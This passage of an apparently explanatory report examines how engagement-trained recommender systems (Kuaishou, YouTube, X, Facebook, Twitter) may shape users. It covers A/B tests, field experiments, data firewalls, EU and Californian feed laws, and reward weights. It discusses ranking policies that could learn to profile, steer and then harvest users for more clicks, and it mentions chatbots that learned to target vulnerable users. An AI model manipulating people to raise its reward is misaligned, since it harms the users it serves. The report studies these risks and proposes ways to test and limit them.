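| YouTube, SlateQ | engagement | days | more engagement time per session than a myopic ranker |
| Kuaishou, retention policy | early return, plus watch time and interactions | many sessions (γ = 0.95) | 0.45% more app openings, 0.2% more daily users |
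| Kuaishou, OneRec | predicted response to each video | one recommendation | 0.54% more time in the main app, 1.24% in Kuaishou Lite |
| Kuaishou, OneRec-V2 | watch time relative to the user's own history, minus dislikes | one recommendation | a further 0.47% and 0.74% |

The newest systems in the table have the shortest horizons, so there is no steady trend towards long-term planning. The table covers only two companies and has no information on how TikTok or Meta train their feeds.

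### A/B tests as an outer loop

Kuaishou trains OneRec with a reward that covers only watch time on the next video. Its engineers chose watch time because it was plentiful and correlated closely with their most important measures, time in the app and seven-day retention, which they then used to judge the finished model. A recommendation's later effects therefore influence what the company deploys, even though the training reward doesn't include them.

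In an *A/B test*, a company gives a new version of the system to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of a control group. Versions that do well become the standard product. *PIT* (2026) reports a 24-day test at Kuaishou. The priority metrics were time spent and seven-day retention, and the control was OneRec-V2, by then the production model. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a seven-day test on Kwai Brazil in which the new version increased usage time per device by 0.37 per cent and the number of users retained on the seventh day by 0.19 per cent.

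An A/B test acts as an outer loop because, like population-based training, it keeps the models with better results. Each user stays with the same version for the whole test, with nothing like context swapping to interfere, so if a version makes its users visit more habitually, their later visits count in its favour.

The tests can also detect very small effects. *PROMISE* (2026) describes a week-long test of a new search method with around 20 million Kuaishou users in the experimental group. Usage time per user on the main app rose by 0.12 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.18. A hundred launches that each raised usage time by 0.1 per cent would compound to a 10.5 per cent increase, with no single step large enough for users to notice.

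Selection by A/B test is a much weaker search than population-based training. A test can select a version that steers users only if it is among the limited number the company tries, and engineers usually design each version for a purpose such as improving predictions or lowering computing costs.

The length of the test also matters. In the worked example, steering fell behind at first and drew level at the thirteenth recommendation. Someone watching short videos gets through thirteen in a few minutes, so a one-week test would easily capture the gain if people changed that fast. If the change took months, the same test would record only the early loss, and the company would drop the version that steers.

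These reports show that companies select for time spent and retention, which is the condition under which an outer loop could favour influencing users. None of them shows that this has happened or measures whether users' preferences changed.

### Switching feeds on and off

In field experiments, researchers change people's feeds and measure the effects on them, usually without access to the ranking model's training.

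*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports the largest such experiment, conducted with Meta during the 2020 United States election. It included more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, a randomly chosen part of each sample got a chronological feed, while the rest kept the algorithmic one. People with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the change had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

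Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* that the ranking may have had political influence even if switching it off changes nothing, because its effects might persist. To find out what effects the algorithm has when it is introduced, researchers also have to switch it on for people who haven't been using it.

In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which allowed Gauthier and colleagues to run an experiment without the company's involvement. They recruited active American users through a survey company and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed before it began.

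The table below shows how people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one changed relative to those who stayed. The last column gives the effect size in standard deviations, where 0.12 would move an average person to about the 55th percentile.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on |
|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 |
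| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 |
| Partisanship and hostility towards the other party | no detectable effect |
| Well-being | no detectable effect |

In raw percentages, 41 per cent of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 per cent of those who stayed. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, as Democrats' views hardly changed. However, the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

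In a group three times as large, switching in the other direction changed the combined index of political attitudes by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. This matches the null result on Facebook and Instagram.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by looking at what people saw and whom they followed. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both versions of their feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as posts in the other version. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts 3 per cent more likely, while posts from news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often.

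People who switched to this feed began to follow more conservative activists. This has a lasting effect, because posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts she found through it, so her feed may not change much in the ways that matter.

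The explanation is plausible but not proven. People who had chosen a chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest and used X more for news. Reweighting the sample to even out such differences did not change the results, but it cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control. About 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed most of the time, so the estimates are probably slightly lower than the effect on people who actually used their assigned feed. The results cover only one platform during one summer.

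Following can also give a myopic policy lasting influence. A follow is an immediate response that many value models reward. For example, it is one of the eight predictions that Kuaishou's retention policy weighs. A ranker that promotes posts likely to lead to a follow changes the user's later feed, even if it is trained only to maximise the next response.

### YouTube with bots and with volunteers

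Research on YouTube has mostly asked whether its recommendations lead people towards extreme videos. Comparing viewers' histories can't answer this, because people who watch partisan videos may have gone looking for them. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) used automated accounts to separate the effect of recommendations from users' own preferences. Each bot first watched the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube would treat it like that user. One bot then kept watching what the user had watched, while others used a fixed rule to choose from YouTube's recommendations.

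On average, the bots that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real users had chosen. The difference was greatest for the heaviest consumers of partisan content. At the time of the study, YouTube's recommendations if anything moderated what people watched. But bots have no opinions, so the method cannot detect whether recommendations change users' preferences. A viewer whose tastes YouTube had shifted years earlier would appear in the data as someone who prefers partisan videos.

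For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and gave some participants balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the slanted recommendations had only limited effects on participants' policy views. This is strong evidence against the idea that a brief run of one-sided recommendations converts people. The experiments did not test months of exposure. The researchers also chose the slant themselves, so the experiments did not test a learning algorithm that searches for videos that would change a particular viewer.

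Ranking can change how people feel about political opponents, even though switching X's own algorithm on or off did not. Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent experiment on X in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity up or down the feed. Changing the ranking this way affected hostility between parties.

### Effects, harm and learned strategies

The evidence that feeds change people is fairly good for behaviour and mixed for beliefs. A/B tests with millions of users clearly show that changing the ranking changes how long people stay and how often they return. X's algorithm shifted some attitudes by about a tenth of a standard deviation, while the studies of Facebook, Instagram and YouTube found little or nothing. These results are compatible because the studies differ in platform and duration, and only the X experiment switched a real platform's algorithm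 on for people who had not been using it.

There is less evidence that these changes harm people. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on well-being in either direction. A shift towards conservative priorities is not a harm in itself, any more than a shift towards liberal ones would be. The steep fall in posts by news organisations is a better argument for harm, but it would need evidence that people became less well informed or regretted the change. More time in an app is also ambiguous as evidence of harm unless it is compared with what users say they want.

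Field studies provide almost no evidence for or against the third claim, that a policy learned a harmful strategy because it raised later reward. No study described here varied the reward or the horizon and also measured how people changed. The tests by Google and Kuaishou varied the training and measured engagement, while the political experiments measured attitudes but did not change how the algorithm was trained.

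X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and raised engagement, as one would expect if its policy had learned that such posts increase engagement. But it may have promoted them only because they drew more immediate responses, and not because they changed users' attitudes. The owner's preferences could also have influenced what it promoted, though Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners.

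A platform could test the claim with tools it already has. It would train several policies that differ only in their discount factor, using the same catalogue, and randomly assign users to them for some months. It would survey users before and after about their interests, attitudes and whether they wanted to spend less time on the service. If the policies with longer horizons changed users more, in a direction they did not endorse, the horizon would be at least part of the cause.

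To find out whether those changes led to more clicks, the platform would then move everyone to a common feed for a week, with recommendations drawn from the same source by the same rule. The rule would have to ignore users' recent history, as random selection or selection purely by popularity does, and leave out accounts they had followed under the earlier policy. Otherwise, the common feed would carry over some of that policy's choices. If people from the long-horizon group still clicked more, the earlier policy would have left them more responsive.

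Finally, the platform could check whether the policy had learned to rely on this effect. It could train another long-horizon policy while reassigning users between policies every day, so that no policy benefited from its own influence. If this policy stopped showing the items that had changed people, while one whose users stayed with it kept showing them, the original policy was probably showing them because of their influence. This reassignment, called context swapping, did not work in the simulated news service, where audiences diverged, but users reassigned at random within one country should be similar enough for a fair trial.

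Researchers would need the survey answers, a record of which policy each user was assigned, and the probability that each policy recommended each item. These probabilities are often missing. Chen and colleagues had to estimate them with a second model because logging them was not feasible across YouTube's many recommenders. The number of participants is a smaller obstacle. At conventional levels of confidence, it takes about 1,100 people per group to detect an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, as large as the one on X, and about 39,000 per group to detect an effect of 0.02.

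## Control over data and feedback signals

An operator or regulator can limit the data and feedback a policy learns from without first proving that the policy has learned something harmful. The policy in the polarisation simulation *profiled* each user from her clicks, *steered* her with opposing posts, and then *harvested* extra clicks with aligned ones.

Two flows of data made this possible. The inputs are the data the policy has about a user when it picks a post, and profiling depends on them. The feedback is the data the company records about the results and uses to train the policy or choose between versions of it. Without feedback connecting the steering posts to the later clicks, the policy could not have learned to steer users.

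### The feedback firewall

To prevent manipulation, Albanie and colleagues first consider limiting how complex a curator algorithm's strategies can be. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, and a strict reading might force companies to use simpler models. But researchers disagree about what makes a model interpretable, and by some criteria a deep neural network is at least as interpretable as a linear formula. Albanie and colleagues also discuss mathematical guarantees, like those for autopilots, and ethical rules built into the algorithm, but they don't expect either to be ready soon.

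Albanie and colleagues propose a short-term measure, a partial *firewall* that restricts the flow of information about how users respond. Without that information, training cannot favour manipulative strategies that work over those that don't, or good recommendations over bad ones. They therefore warn that a careless firewall would stop companies from improving their service.

They leave open what the firewall should block. It could remove a few facts from each user's record, stop one visit from being linked to the next, hold back or pool people's responses, or exclude data about behaviour and keep only what people say they want.

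### Barring sensitive attributes

The mildest restriction removes facts such as political views or health from the policy's inputs. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, already has a similar rule for advertising. It bans ads targeted by profiling with sensitive personal data, as Tech Policy Press' *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* explains. The ban does not cover ordinary posts in a feed.

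Such a rule is meant to prevent profiling, but clicks reveal much of the same information. In the earlier gambling example, suppose the service does not record which 2 per cent of users have a gambling problem. If a user clicks the first betting post she sees, the probability that she has a gambling problem rises from 2 to 34 per cent. If she also clicks the second, it rises to 93 per cent. The policy would then estimate a 0.47 probability that she clicks the next betting post, well above the 0.2 for cookery, without any label for gambling.

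The rule barely reduces personalisation, and achieves little, because other inputs still predict the attribute. It can also make harm harder to find, because a company with no data on who has a gambling problem cannot check how its feed treats them. A stricter rule would remove every input that predicts the attribute, first betting clicks and then perhaps football clicks and late-night use. Each removal would make the feed worse for people without a problem, and an outer loop would favour whichever version of the recommender made the best use of the remaining proxies.

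### Cutting the link between visits

Under a second design, the policy starts each visit with an empty record, and training credits a recommendation only with rewards from the same visit. The policy then has to profile, steer and harvest within one visit. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the visit lasts. The table applies the numbers from the worked steering example to visits of different lengths:

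| Recommendations per visit | Expected clicks without steering | Expected clicks with the best steering plan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.20 | no plan does better | none |
| 10 | 4.00 | 4.07 | 2% |
| 15 | 6.00 | 6.98 | 16% |
| 30 | 12.00 | 17.95 | 50% |

These figures are for a policy that is told in advance which side the user is on, so the real gains would be smaller. The cut would remove most of the incentive on a news site where people open a handful of articles, but much less of it on a short-video app, where people can watch 30 clips in one sitting. It also wouldn't stop a feed from exploiting someone's difficulty in putting the phone down, because that increases engagement within the same visit.

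The service would also lose useful information. If Dana likes recipes, she would have to show it again every time she opened the app. The service could keep her lists of followed and blocked accounts, but earlier recommendations would then still influence later visits through the accounts she follows.

Even if training excludes users' later visits, those visits can still influence which version of a recommender a company keeps, because A/B tests count them. To prevent this, the company would have to judge new versions only on single visits, and it could then overlook a version that gradually drove people away.

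### Delaying or aggregating outcomes

If the service withholds each response from the policy for a day, the policy can't profile a new user during her first visit or react when she becomes more responsive. But it can still use yesterday's clicks to infer which side she is on, and training on old logs can still teach it that steering users increases engagement. A delay therefore blocks only strategies that need a quick reaction. It also makes the feed slow to pick up passing interests, such as interest in that evening's football match.

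Aggregation goes further, because the service reports responses only as totals for groups of users. Nobody can then match a steering post to the same person's later clicks. This prevents individual profiling and removes the link between steering and harvesting, but it also prevents most personalisation. The policy could still learn what is popular in a region or language, but not that a particular user likes recipes.

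Even so, a company can find the steering plan from totals alone by trying different plans on different groups. If ten users like the one in the worked example get the steering plan and ten more get only aligned posts, the expected difference is about 6 clicks per user, more than five times the typical chance variation of 1.1. An A/B test makes this kind of comparison, so a firewall around the training data also has to cover the company's experiments.

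### Training on explicit signals

The remaining design trains on what people say they want (topics they choose, survey answers, or taps on "show me less") instead of clicks and watch time. This mainly affects harvesting, because extra clicks no longer earn any reward. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, this design also gives more weight to the reflective self, which would ask for fewer moreish videos even while the impulsive self keeps watching them.

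People rate far fewer posts than they see, so a feed trained on stated preferences would learn slowly, especially about new posts and about users who seldom give feedback. A company might estimate the missing ratings with a model that predicts survey answers from watch time, but the feed would then depend on behavioural data again. It might also train on stated preferences but choose between versions of the recommender by time spent, a measure Kuaishou uses when it tests its recommenders.

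Explicit feedback doesn't prevent targeting either. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to target vulnerable users from ratings alone. If a user sincerely asks for more weight-loss posts, a feed that follows her requests may serve her just as badly as one that tracks how long she looks at each post.

### Europe's non-profiling option

Existing laws mostly restrict the inputs to recommender systems. Article 38 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender system, at least one version that does not use profiling. "Very large" means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their interests or behaviour.

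The article does not specify what the alternative should be. According to BPCC, a British-Polish chamber of commerce, platforms decide this themselves and typically show friends' posts in chronological order. A separate provision, Article 27(3), requires platforms with several options to let users switch between them at any time, using an easy-to-reach control.

Two campaign groups allege that large platforms have broken these rules. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil-rights organisation, complained about access to the option on Meta's services. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, complained that YouTube makes the option counter-intuitive and hard to reach. EDRi also wants platforms to stop nudging users back to the company's preferred setting.

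Choosing such a feed does not by itself stop a company from recording what the user does and using that data later. The EDPB (2025), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, tells platforms in its guidelines on how the DSA and the GDPR fit together to present the options equally, not to nudge people towards profiling, and to stop collecting and processing personal data for profiling while the option without profiling is on. The last point brings Article 38 closer to a firewall because it restricts what the company learns as well as what the feed uses.

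A feed without profiles can protect people with unusual weaknesses, such as the gamblers in the earlier example, but it offers less protection against weaknesses that most people share. Dezfouli and colleagues' key-pressing adversary needed no personal data, and a feed of generally popular videos could also favour the ones that people find hardest to stop watching.

A recommender can also gain clicks by steering users when it has no profiles of them. Suppose half the users are firmly left-wing and half firmly right-wing, with the click rates from the worked example, and the policy can't tell them apart. If everyone sees 30 left-wing posts, the left-wing users produce 12 expected clicks each and the right-wing users 3, for an average of 7.5. If everyone sees 7 right-wing posts and then 23 left-wing ones, the left-wing users produce 17.95 and the right-wing users 5.1, which raises the average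 to 11.5 but makes both groups more partisan. A truly chronological option rules out such a plan, but Article 38 doesn't require chronological order.

### The Commission's guidelines on minors

Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on meeting this requirement cover feedback signals in more detail than the DSA's articles do. They define *implicit engagement-based signals* as activity data used to infer preferences, such as viewing time and click-through rates. *Explicit user-provided signals* are deliberate feedback, such as chosen topics, survey answers, reports and "I am not interested" buttons.

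Under the guidelines, platforms should prioritise explicit signals when recommending content to minors. They should use implicit signals only with safeguards, and only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests. Their recommenders should not use any behavioural data from outside the platform, or process enough data from within it to capture all or most of what the minor does there.

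These limits apply directly to profiling, but their wording gives platforms wide discretion. A company could conclude that using watch time is in a child's best interests because it helps find suitable videos. The guidelines also leave unclear whether a like counts as an explicit signal. Liking a video is a deliberate action, but likes already count as engagement in value models, and an impulsive like is weak evidence of what a teenager would choose on reflection.

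Minors should also be able to reset their recommendations completely and permanently. Deleting the profile cannot undo changes in the user, however. Someone who has been through the steering plan in the worked example still clicks aligned posts more often after a reset, so a new profile would form faster than the first one did.

The measures are recommendations, according to the Polish regulator UKE's *Guidelines on the protection of minors* (2025). But the Commission will use them to assess whether platforms comply with Article 28(1) (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). A company that ignores them therefore takes a legal risk, although it can try to show that other measures protect minors equally well.

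### Addictive-feed laws in the United States

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, requires a service to get a parent's verifiable consent before providing an "addictive feed" to a user it knows is a minor. The law, as set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), defines an addictive feed as one that recommends, selects or prioritises several pieces of user-generated or user-shared media based on information the user provided, or other information associated with the user or their device. The service must also let parents limit time on the feed, with a default of one hour a day, and switch the child to a feed that uses no personal information except age.

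The exemptions resemble two of the firewall designs. A feed may use information that is not persistently tied to the user or her device, as long as that information doesn't rely on her earlier history on the platform. It may also act on her express requests, such as to see or block a certain creator's posts. The definition covers how a feed selects posts but not how the company trains or tests its models, so a service could give teenagers a feed that ranks videos by how well they hold attention across all users.

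New York's 2024 SAFE for Kids Act also requires parental consent for addictive feeds. It left the details to the state's attorney general, whose office proposed rules in September 2025.

A second Californian law, AB 1709, removes the parents' choice. It bars platforms from offering addictive feeds, autoplay and other "addictive features" to anyone under 16. Children under 16 may still keep accounts without these features. According to Infobae's *California prohibirá desde 2027 los feeds personalizados y la reproducción automática* (2026), the law's definition of an addictive feed covers recommendations based on history, profile or other persistent information. Penalties are up to $50,000 per affected child for intentional violations and $25,000 for negligent ones. Only public authorities can enforce the law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for services covered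 by SB 976 to comply with the attorney general's rules on checking users' ages.

Both laws have been challenged on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. SB 976 has mostly survived so far. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let most of it take effect while a challenge by the trade group NetChoice continued (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children*, 2025). Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases, with evidence of how their feeds work.

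On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block SB 976's feed provisions for the companies. They had argued that a personalised feed expresses an editorial message, roughly that the user will find this content interesting, and that people choose the algorithm's objective, including when it is maximum engagement. Davila replied that the companies don't decide what is interesting but predict it from the user's own data. He called the result "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". In his view, content moderation is different because written rules, such as those against hate speech, express the company's judgement, and SB 976 doesn't restrict moderation.

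If this reasoning holds, a legislature can restrict the data a feed uses more easily than its content. A feed that changes its users' interests is poorly described as a mirror of them, but that might not help the companies' free-speech claim, since a strategy that nobody at the company chose is hard to present as its message. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, rejects the ruling, arguing that it harms the platforms' free speech and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently.

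The ruling is preliminary, and the companies have appealed. Later in August, Davila also declined to suspend the provisions during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit will probably hear the case in spring 2027.

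The same three companies sued over AB 1709 on 4 November 2026. TikTok's lawyers object that the law stops a mother from approving a personalised feed for her 15-year-old, even if she has reviewed the app and set a 30-minute limit. On 3 December the state's lawyers refused to delay enforcement voluntarily, arguing that the companies had waited too long to sue (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*).

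Age limits on profiling also require more data about users' ages. Under a companion law, AB 1856, operating systems must ask for the age of a device's main user and pass an age band to apps. EFF, a digital-rights group, opposed AB 1709 partly because it thought the bill threatened the privacy of all Californians, not only children. To limit a similar risk, the European Commission's guidelines rule out any other use of data collected to check someone's age.

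### Who would use a non-personalised feed

A non-profiling option protects only the people who use it. In its guidelines, the Commission cites evidence that users tend to keep default settings, and asks platforms with such an option to consider making it the default for minors. Article 38 doesn't require that default for anyone, so a platform can comply while nearly all its users stay on the profiled feed. SB 976 reverses the default for minors, and AB 1709 leaves no setting to change. Meta accepted an intermediate arrangement in a settlement with American states in August 2026. Teenagers can choose a non-algorithmic feed and parents can make it the default, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026).

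There is little public evidence on how many people choose a chronological feed. About a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X were already using its chronological feed, so a sizeable minority may choose one when it is available. But the choices of active X users are weak evidence of what people would do if the setting were hard to find, or on an app where they follow few accounts.

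The quality of the non-profiled feed matters as much as which feed is the default. Article 38 doesn't require the non-profiled feed to be good, and a platform earns less from a feed that people use less. Even a well-intentioned company would struggle to make a good one for short videos, where most of what people watch comes from strangers. Google similarly objects to AB 1709 because, it says, personalised recommendations help young viewers find age-appropriate videos. Part of this objection would not apply to SB 976, which appears to let a feed use signals about whether the user is a minor.

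The reason people reject a non-personalised feed, or use it less, is hard to identify. The Facebook and Instagram users who spent less time on a chronological feed in the 2020 election experiment may have found the posts less interesting, or they may have found it easier to stop. A platform could distinguish between these explanations by giving people each feed for several weeks, then presenting both options equally and asking which they wanted to keep. If many chose the feed they had used less, time spent on the other would be a poor measure of what they wanted.

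## Control over the reward

Besides restricting data, an operator can change the aim of training itself by choosing which user responses earn reward and how much each earns. Facebook did this in 2018, and leaked documents describe what happened in unusual detail.

### Facebook's 2018 weights

In late 2017, Facebook's users were liking, commenting on and resharing posts less than before. The company developed a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in just over a month and built it into the News Feed ranking in early 2018. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would favour posts that spark conversations between people. He told CNN at the time that Facebook had been slightly overvaluing time spent on the platform.

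Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report from 2021, gives the point values from an internal note:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare (roughly, five or more different words) | 30 |

Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers.

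The company had asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Its data scientists also studied experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments, to predict how many new posts their authors would write. The weights therefore combined what people found meaningful with what made them post more. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of the posts.

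By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. During 2018, interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the feed all rose, although the change reduced daily use on Android phones in India. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

An internal memo from November 2018 reported that links to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers drew more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and warned that some publishers would exploit this. Another internal note, from April 2019, recorded complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80 per cent negative. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes an internal researcher who said Spanish parties had learnt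 that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report which found that the ranking change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns.

The complaints describe a path to harm that the earlier simulations left out. Even if a ranking policy never learns to steer its readers, people can see which posts the reward favours and write more of them. But the parties were describing their own conduct, and had an interest in blaming Facebook for it. There is also no comparison group to show how negative their posts would have become under the old weights.

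The "angry" reaction got the most attention afterwards. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook had counted every reaction emoji as five likes since 2017. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of press coverage, posts that drew many angry reactions were more often toxic or low quality, and cutting the reaction's weight limited their spread. Facebook first lowered the weight to 1.5 points, then planned to set it to zero from about October 2020. A planning document indicates that staff had asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

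Removing one signal has a limited effect when others carry the same information. Suppose a recipe gets 100 likes and 2 long comments, while an argument about parking gets 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and 8 long comments. With the 2018 weights, and ignoring closeness, the recipe scores 160 and the argument 360. If angry reactions are given a weight of zero, the argument still scores 260.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

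Facebook's documents can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of Twitter designed to separate the two and to check whether people wanted the posts the ranking showed them.

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They answered further questions about political tweets.

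The table gives the difference between the engagement-ranked tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | not asked | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's opponents or allies | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the opposing side | not asked | −0.17 |
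| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Readers also reported more happiness, sadness and anxiety with the engagement-ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, because they assumed that a company that tests for retention would favour pleasant feeds.

The last row is the most useful for choosing a reward. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed. But participants liked its tweets only slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, and they wanted its political tweets less. A reward based on engagement would still be higher for the engagement-ranked feed because of the extra time.

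The researchers then re-ranked each person's tweets, about twenty in all, by whether the person had said they wanted more like them, didn't, or were indifferent. The ten highest-ranked tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement feed. But most of this improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so the re-ranked feed was also more one-sided.

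Changing how ties were broken avoided much of this drawback. Many tweets tied, and the original version ordered them at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed had far fewer hostile tweets and no longer showed more tweets from the reader's own side.

The audit covers one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole. About half of the tweets available for re-ranking came from the engagement feed, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other political side to choose from. Participants' feelings about each tweet may also have faded by the next day.

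Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, offer a possible explanation for the gap between engagement and stated wishes. They surveyed 715 American X users about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to detect those values in posts. On average, users' own values correlated positively with the values in posts from accounts they followed (0.30) but negatively with the values that the ranking promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

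People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched them much less closely, perhaps because people reply to argue. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement, yet X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. If all other engagement counted the same as a like, replies at that weight would make up about two thirds of the weighted total. Epstein and colleagues didn't vary the weight, and they had engagement records for only 149 people, so this explanation remains untested. X could test it by lowering the weight on replies for a random group of users.

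### Asking users

A platform can also add a term for predicted survey answers to the value model. It asks a small share of users a question such as "How interested are you in this post?" and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer.

That term changes the ranking only if its weight is large enough. In the earlier example, with a comment weight of 10, the parking argument scored 0.62 and the recipe 0.36. Suppose the survey model predicts a probability of 0.6 that Dana would say she wanted the recipe, and 0.3 for the argument. If the new term has a weight of 0.5, the argument still ranks higher, with 0.77 to the recipe's 0.66. If the weight is 1, the recipe ranks higher, with 0.96 to the argument's 0.92.

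Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already use such predictors and that doing so can improve retention. But engagement still dominates, and a company that keeps a survey term only when it improves retention is still selecting for retention.

In a preprint of the audit, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) mention two methods that make more use of engagement data. One counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what people say they want. The other infers satisfaction from when people return to the platform, since someone who stayed up too late watching videos might take longer to return. But as with Kuaishou's return times, habit could explain some of those visits.

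Users could instead set the weights themselves. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people choose how much weight their feed gave to different values, then ranked posts by how strongly they expressed those values. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, these feeds matched people's values and differed substantially from their engagement-driven feeds. Epstein, who also worked on the study, said in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that such re-ranking would not solve everything and might only echo people's tastes.

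### Quality and bridging

*Quality signals* score a post by its own properties, such as whether it is toxic or comes from a reliable news source. The score doesn't depend on how Dana reacts, so the system can't raise it by changing her interests. Changing them could still increase the reward if the reward is the total quality of all the posts she views, because a longer session then earns more and the system again has an incentive to keep her scrolling. Using the average quality per post avoids this.

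Somebody has to decide what counts as quality, which is hard to do without favouring one side in politics. *Bridging-based ranking* tries to avoid this by promoting posts that people with different views approve of. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users. If 80 per cent of left-wing users and 10 per cent of right-wing users approve of one post, and 40 per cent of each group approve of another, the first has the higher average approval (45 per cent against 40). A simple bridging score uses the approval in whichever group likes the post less, so it ranks the second post higher (40 against 10).

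X uses a more elaborate version to choose which of its Community Notes, short corrections written by users, to display under posts. In simplified form, it models each user's rating of a note as

rating = overall average + user's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (user's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, so nobody has to label users as left or right. The last term accounts for approval that comes from shared opinions. A note does well if its general helpfulness remains high after the system subtracts this approval.

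Bridging works better for judging corrections than for ranking a whole feed. It can give a true report a low score because one side rejects it, while uncontroversial posts such as pictures of kittens easily score well. A long-horizon policy could also raise bridging scores by making its users' opinions more alike. Some people would welcome that, but the policy would still be influencing users in a way nobody had chosen.

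### Rewards learned from whole histories

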